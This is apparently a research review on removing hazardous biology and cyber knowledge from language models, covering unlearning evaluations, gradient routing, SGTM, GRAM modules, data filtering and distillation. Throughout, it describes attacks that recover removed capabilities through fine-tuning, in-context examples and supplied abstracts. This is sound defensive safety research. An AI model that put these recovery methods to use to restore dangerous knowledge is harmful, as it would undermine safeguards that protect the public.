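An unlearned model can seem to resist recovery of the removed knowledge when it is actually just damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. Some other versions recovered little only because their general behaviour had collapsed. CIR, MCU and RepSelect pass a check for such damage, since their MMLU scores stayed close to the original.

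The published tests of MCU and RepSelect appear to come only from their designers, and the largest model tested has 16 billion weights. The forget sets also covered little knowledge, with 189 biology questions and 298 cyber questions for RepSelect and fewer for CIR. Sondej and Yang estimate that real protection would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. It isn't known whether the damage would stay negligible at that scale. If removing each fact did the same small amount of damage, removing 20,000 facts would do 100 times as much damage as removing 200.

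### Tendencies return more easily

RepSelect's results were much weaker for the tendency to encourage animal abuse. Before any fine-tuning, the original Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers an average probability of 15.6% per token, and RepSelect lowered this to 12.8%. After fine-tuning on other harmful answers, the RepSelect model reached 17.8%, above the original model's initial 15.6%. The baselines did even worse, since fine-tuning reversed almost all of their effect.

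Sondej and colleagues compare each edited model with an unedited one after the same fine-tuning. On this dataset, the reduction was about 13%. They point out that the effect compounds over a long answer. If every token is 13% less likely, the probability of a 50-token answer falls to 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.1%, of its value in the unedited model.

The arithmetic is right, but it concerns the probability of one exact answer. At about 20% per token, even the unedited model would write any particular 50-token answer less than once in 10³⁴ attempts, yet it could give some harmful answer every time. Suppose a model always gives harmful advice and picks each word from 20 equally likely ones, so each has a probability of 5%. If the model chooses from 23 instead, that probability falls to 4.3%, a 13% reduction. Any exact 50-word answer becomes about 1,000 times less likely, but every answer is still harmful.

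The measure is more meaningful for facts, because a question such as which gene a mutation affects has one right answer and few ways to phrase it. Sondej and colleagues also had the Llama model write its own answers to the biology questions after relearning. With RepSelect, its replies contained 16.9% of the words in the correct answer, compared with 25.2% for the best baseline and 28.3% for the original model. For a tendency, the equivalent test would be to sample many replies and have judges count the harmful ones.

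RepSelect held up better against attackers who can only write prompts. With RepSelect's settings tuned for this kind of attack and five harmful examples in the prompt, the edited Llama model assigned harmful answers about animals a probability of 1.3% per token, compared with 20.0% for the original model.

Sondej and Yang expected tendencies to be harder to remove than facts when they designed CIR. Their method protects whatever the examples in the forget set have in common, treating it as irrelevant. That makes sense for a list of separate facts, which share mostly grammar and general biology. But sycophantic replies also share their sycophancy, so a filter that protects the common directions may protect the sycophancy it is supposed to remove.

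## Separating a capability during training so that it can be removed

Developers can choose where a model will store a capability before training starts, rather than searching for it in the finished model. They reserve some weights, steer what the model learns from hazardous text into them, and delete them after training. In tests on small models, restoring the deleted knowledge took about as much fine-tuning as teaching it to a model that had never seen it. The approach requires a new training run and some way to recognise hazardous text. The largest model tested this way has five billion weights.

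### Gradient routing

Ordinary training lets every example change every weight. It works backwards through the network to compute gradients, which show how a small change at each point would affect the error. The gradient at a point v is a sum of contributions from the later points u that v feeds into. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, multiplies each contribution by a factor that depends on the example:

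gradient at v = Σ_u α(v,u) · (gradient at u) · (∂u/∂v)

Training is ordinary when every α is 1. Setting an α to 0 blocks the corresponding path, but the model still uses the whole network to make its prediction.

Suppose a model's output on hazardous text is a + b, where a is an ordinary weight and b is a reserved one. Initially, a = 1 and b = 0, and the correct output is 3. The two weights have equal gradients, so ordinary training raises them equally, to a = 2 and b = 1. Deleting b then leaves an output of 2, so the model keeps half of what it learned. With routing, training changes only b, raising it to 2, and deleting b returns the output to 1.

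The reserved weights can also learn from related text that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and confined what it learned from predicting the word "California" to one entry of its activations in the middle layers. That entry also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not routed those words. They call this absorption. Once the reserved weights help predict related text, the error on that text is smaller, so the other weights learn less from it. In the example above, if the model trains on an unlabelled hazardous text when b is already 2, the output is already correct and a does not change.

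Absorption matters most when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove a 28-million-weight model's ability to predict children's stories about forests and trees. When they labelled only some of these stories, deleting the reserved units removed more of this ability than filtering out the labelled stories did, even after fine-tuning on 64 forest stories, but the model became worse at predicting other stories. When they labelled every forest story, filtering was the most robust method, and routing did no better than RMU once they corrected for general damage.

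Their largest test, on a model with 700 million weights, was less selective. The researchers routed 20 tokens such as "virus" and "DNA" into 80 feed-forward units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by about 1.7 on hazardous biology text and about 1.9 on ordinary web text. After a short repair on web text and further training on two hazardous documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on the biology text and 0.03 higher on the web text. Some of the removal was specific to biology, but much of the initial effect was general damage.

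### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces selective gradient masking (SGTM), a less disruptive version of the original method, which blocks gradients partway through the network and so distorts the updates to other weights. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the update. It reserves one attention head and 64 feed-forward units in every layer and treats three kinds of text differently.

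| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as hazardous | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as harmless | Ordinary only | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training on harmless text with the reserved weights switched off makes the model less dependent on them, so deleting them later does less damage. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. This changes each feed-forward matrix by a matrix of rank at most 64, but unlike the edits in earlier sections, it removes weights that the model was trained to work without.

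Shilov and colleagues tested how well SGTM works when some labels are missing. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The equivalent of 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had therefore leaked into the ordinary weights. Filtering leaks 100% by this definition, because a model trained on filtered data learns normally from any Spanish the filter misses.

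Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. These figures may be too low, because deleting weights can make a model give Spanish words extremely low probabilities without removing what it learned about them. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests but not when they measured leakage. Spanish also has its own vocabulary, which makes it easier to separate from English than virology is from the rest of biology.

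They looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly each kind of text would change each group of weights, relative to the weights' size, if nothing were masked. Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights, and English text mainly changed the ordinary ones. But both languages changed the ordinary weights by similar amounts. The low leakage must therefore depend partly on the direction of the updates, which they did not measure.

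### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Wybitul and colleagues later adapted this setup to vary entanglement. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so the labeling errors occurred naturally, such as biology content in an article classified as medicine. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

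The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text equally well. A high figure means that much of the capability was removed, which is the goal for biology but collateral damage for other text.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
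| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models have negative figures for other topics because the compute saved on biology was used to train them on more text about everything else. SGTM removed the most biology, but it did considerably more damage to neighbouring subjects than the weak filter. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM gives the better trade-off because it had forgotten more biology at any given level of performance on those subjects. To match SGTM's performance, however, they had to use filtered models from partway through training, whereas a developer would use the finished model.

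Separating the capability during training showed its clearest advantage over unlearning after training in the relearning test. The researchers fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology text and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
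| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and restoring what SGTM had removed took about two thirds as much. General damage to the model does not seem to explain this. When Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtered models stopped early enough to be equally weak on general topics, SGTM still took about as many steps to relearn biology as the weak filter. But its loss fell faster at first, which suggests that SGTM had suppressed part of the knowledge rather than removing it.

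A developer might also want to keep the full model for trusted users, such as medical researchers. The standard version of SGTM is poorly suited to this. Even before deletion, a model trained with it predicted biology text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute, because so few weights were allowed to learn the subject. With looser masking, the model matched an ordinary one trained with 30% less compute before deletion and 88% less after it.

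### Modules that developers can switch on and off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for keeping both versions, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). It adds a small feed-forward module to every layer for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where E_core is the main feed-forward block, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four subjects, one model has 16 possible configurations.

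When the model trains on virology text, the virology module is switched on and learns from every batch. In the main experiment, the rest of the model also learned from half of these batches, which makes the separation less strict but helps the model learn the subject. During 20% of the general batches, a random module is also switched on so that the model performs well on general text in any configuration.

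The researchers compared GRAM with a simpler method based on LoRA. They trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a LoRA adapter for each subject on a mixture of general text and text about that subject. Deleting an adapter restores the frozen model, which was never trained on that subject.

The compute ratio measures how well a model predicts a kind of text. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts it as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The most complete published figures come from a model with 26 million weights, trained on children's stories so that four topics could be removed. MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training, pushes the model towards giving every possible next token the same probability.

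| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, separate models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowledge of ordinary English, and the filtered models scored 0.78 without training on the topic. A ratio of 0.77 on a removed topic therefore does not mean that 77% of the knowledge survived. The lower scores with LoRA partly reflect a weaker model, since it also scored lower on general stories.

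Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The general text included scientific papers in the same format as the sensitive ones, so differences in scores came mainly from the content. GRAM and LoRA scored close to filtering on general text, on the subjects that were kept and on those that were removed. Fine-tuning on 512 passages from each removed subject reversed most of MaxEnt's effect but much less of GRAM's and LoRA's.

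Switching on all four GRAM modules left performance on virology unchanged, while adding all four LoRA adapters together made every subject worse. Roland and colleagues do not yet know why. In tests on models with 400 million weights, GRAM was also better at removing subjects when they hid half the labels. Its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which had to treat unlabelled text as general. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99. It needed a different design for this test, with much smaller modules.

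### What a low-rank module can hold

The LoRA results show that a low-rank addition can hold most of what a model learns from specialised text. Each adapter in the 800-million-weight model had a rank of about 128, in matrices whose rank could be as high as 1,600. That is a small share of the possible rank, but much larger than the rank of 1 or 2 in the edits that change behaviour. Each adapter had about 49 million trainable values, so it could store about 12 megabytes at the 2 bits per value that Tan and colleagues measured for rank-1 adapters.

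Roland and colleagues also checked whether the low-rank form mattered. In models with 100 million weights, they trained LoRA modules with GRAM's procedure and feed-forward modules with the LoRA procedure, keeping the number of weights the same. The results depended on the procedure and hardly at all on the type of module. So in these experiments a capability is removable because training kept it out of the other weights, and a low-rank module is one convenient place to put it.

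These adapters contain the knowledge, so removing one leaves a model that has to be trained on the subject. Removing an adapter that only suppresses a capability brings the capability back.

The experiments do not show that an ordinary model stores virology in 128 dimensions. The researchers chose that rank to match the size of GRAM's modules, and training could not change it, so a smaller rank might have been enough. The adapters also held only what the general text had not already taught, and they learned from a small amount of data in a single pass, which favours LoRA. Biderman and colleagues' results on code suggest that a larger subject would need a higher rank.

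### What happens as models grow

Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the amount of text in proportion to model size. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of filtering at every size. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, while general performance stayed near that of an ordinary model. One likely reason is that small models mostly learn general language from specialist text, while larger ones learn more of the specialist content, which a filtered model cannot learn from other text.

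In a July 2026 summary of the work, the researchers note that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The ratio falls because ordinary models improve even faster. The absolute level matters more for safety, since the danger depends on what a model can help someone do.

Part of the larger models' improvement in resistance to fine-tuning also comes from the test's design. The attacker always had about 0.5 million tokens from each subject, which was about a fifth of the subject's original training text for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest. An attacker whose data grew with the model might do much better. The two largest sizes had only one training run each. The 5-billion-weight GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology when its module was on, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they combined gradients.

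### Never learning the material

All these methods are compared with filtering the training data, because a model cannot store facts that are missing from its data and that it cannot infer from the rest. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on 550 billion tokens of text. A first stage that needed little compute flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from hazardous biology papers. More than 90% of documents passed without being flagged. In one version, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and returned those it classified as harmless to the training data. The filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

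The filtered models performed as well as the unfiltered one on subjects outside biology. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over ten times as much as the post-training defences tested alongside them could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains adapters to scramble a model's activations on hazardous text, but it did not raise the filtered models' biology scores.

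A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest option, so the experimenters removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at chance on that version. Filtering worked less well on the multiple-choice version, where circuit breaking was more effective.

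Filtering cannot stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered hazardous questions well. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract. *Deep Ignorance* points out that a model adds less danger when the user could read the source directly. That is less reassuring if the model can combine many sources into a plan. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness, and GRAM's modules offer no obvious protection either.

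Filtering also removes harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, its precision is 44%, so more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* reduces this waste by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. It reports a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medical text in a model with 1.8 billion weights, while preserving the model's ability in related subjects. With filtering, a developer who wants five versions of a model with different knowledge must train five models, whereas GRAM needs one training run.

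### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

If a model has already learned the material, its developer can copy its behaviour into new weights by distillation, which trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the first one's predictions. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why the student's starting point matters. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two models behaved almost identically.

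When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student model trained from random weights on the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Testing outputs alone would have given little sign that the formerly bilingual model still had this capability.

In practice, a developer who needs to remove a capability doesn't have a model that never saw the material. Lee and colleagues instead applied an ordinary unlearning method and distilled the result into a student with random weights. This made relearning much slower with all three unlearning methods they tried, and in some cases nearly as slow as after filtering. Faults in the teacher also carry over to the student. In a test that removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction, RMU left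 the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the kept skills, compared with 80% for MaxEnt, and distillation worked less well after RMU.

A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of starting from scratch:

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. With α = 0.6, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 before the noise is added. Distillation then restores the student's performance. A larger α slows relearning but requires longer distillation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the original training data.

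Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, which leaves out the compute needed to run the teacher. A training step usually takes about three times as much compute as a prediction, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third. On that estimate, UNDO would use 80% to 107% as much compute as retraining. Needing fewer labels is then a stronger argument for UNDO than saving compute, except for developers who already planned to distil their model.

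The results on hazardous knowledge were also more modest. UNDO made Gemma-2-2B relearn WMDP material more slowly but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.9% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original training data contained.

### Labels, overlap and scale

All these methods require a developer to decide what counts as dangerous, and the training-time methods require that decision before training begins. If a new danger is discovered after training, CIR and RepSelect can at least be tried on the existing model, whereas GRAM has no module for it. Absorption reduces the number of labels needed. However, Roland and colleagues hid labels at random, while a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as hazardous details in an unusual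 format or language. If all the labelled examples look alike, the reserved weights may not respond to unlabelled examples that look different.

Overlap with legitimate science is harder to deal with. Cloud and colleagues suggest that routing could separate a narrower part of biology than filtering can, since the model still trains on the whole document and may learn its harmless content in parameters outside the part to be removed. But they acknowledge that removing a capability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it. In the Wikipedia test, removing biology with SGTM substantially damaged the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry. Roland and colleagues likewise say that clean separation may be impossible with any method when subjects overlap too much. A model that retains enough general biology might also reconstruct some of what a deleted module contained.

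The experiments so far use models much smaller than the leading ones and don't test them under the conditions in which leading models are used. SGTM's largest model has 254 million weights, too few for a meaningful score on WMDP, and the SGTM and GRAM experiments both rely on text prediction to measure capabilities. Neither shows whether a separated capability stays separate when developers later train the model to follow instructions. That training could build the deleted module's capability into the main weights, especially if its examples include the sensitive subject.

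Developers have gone further with filtering than with modules. *Deep Ignorance* notes that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. The company AE Studio developed GRAM with Anthropic. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues described the work as preliminary and said Anthropic had not applied it to its production models.
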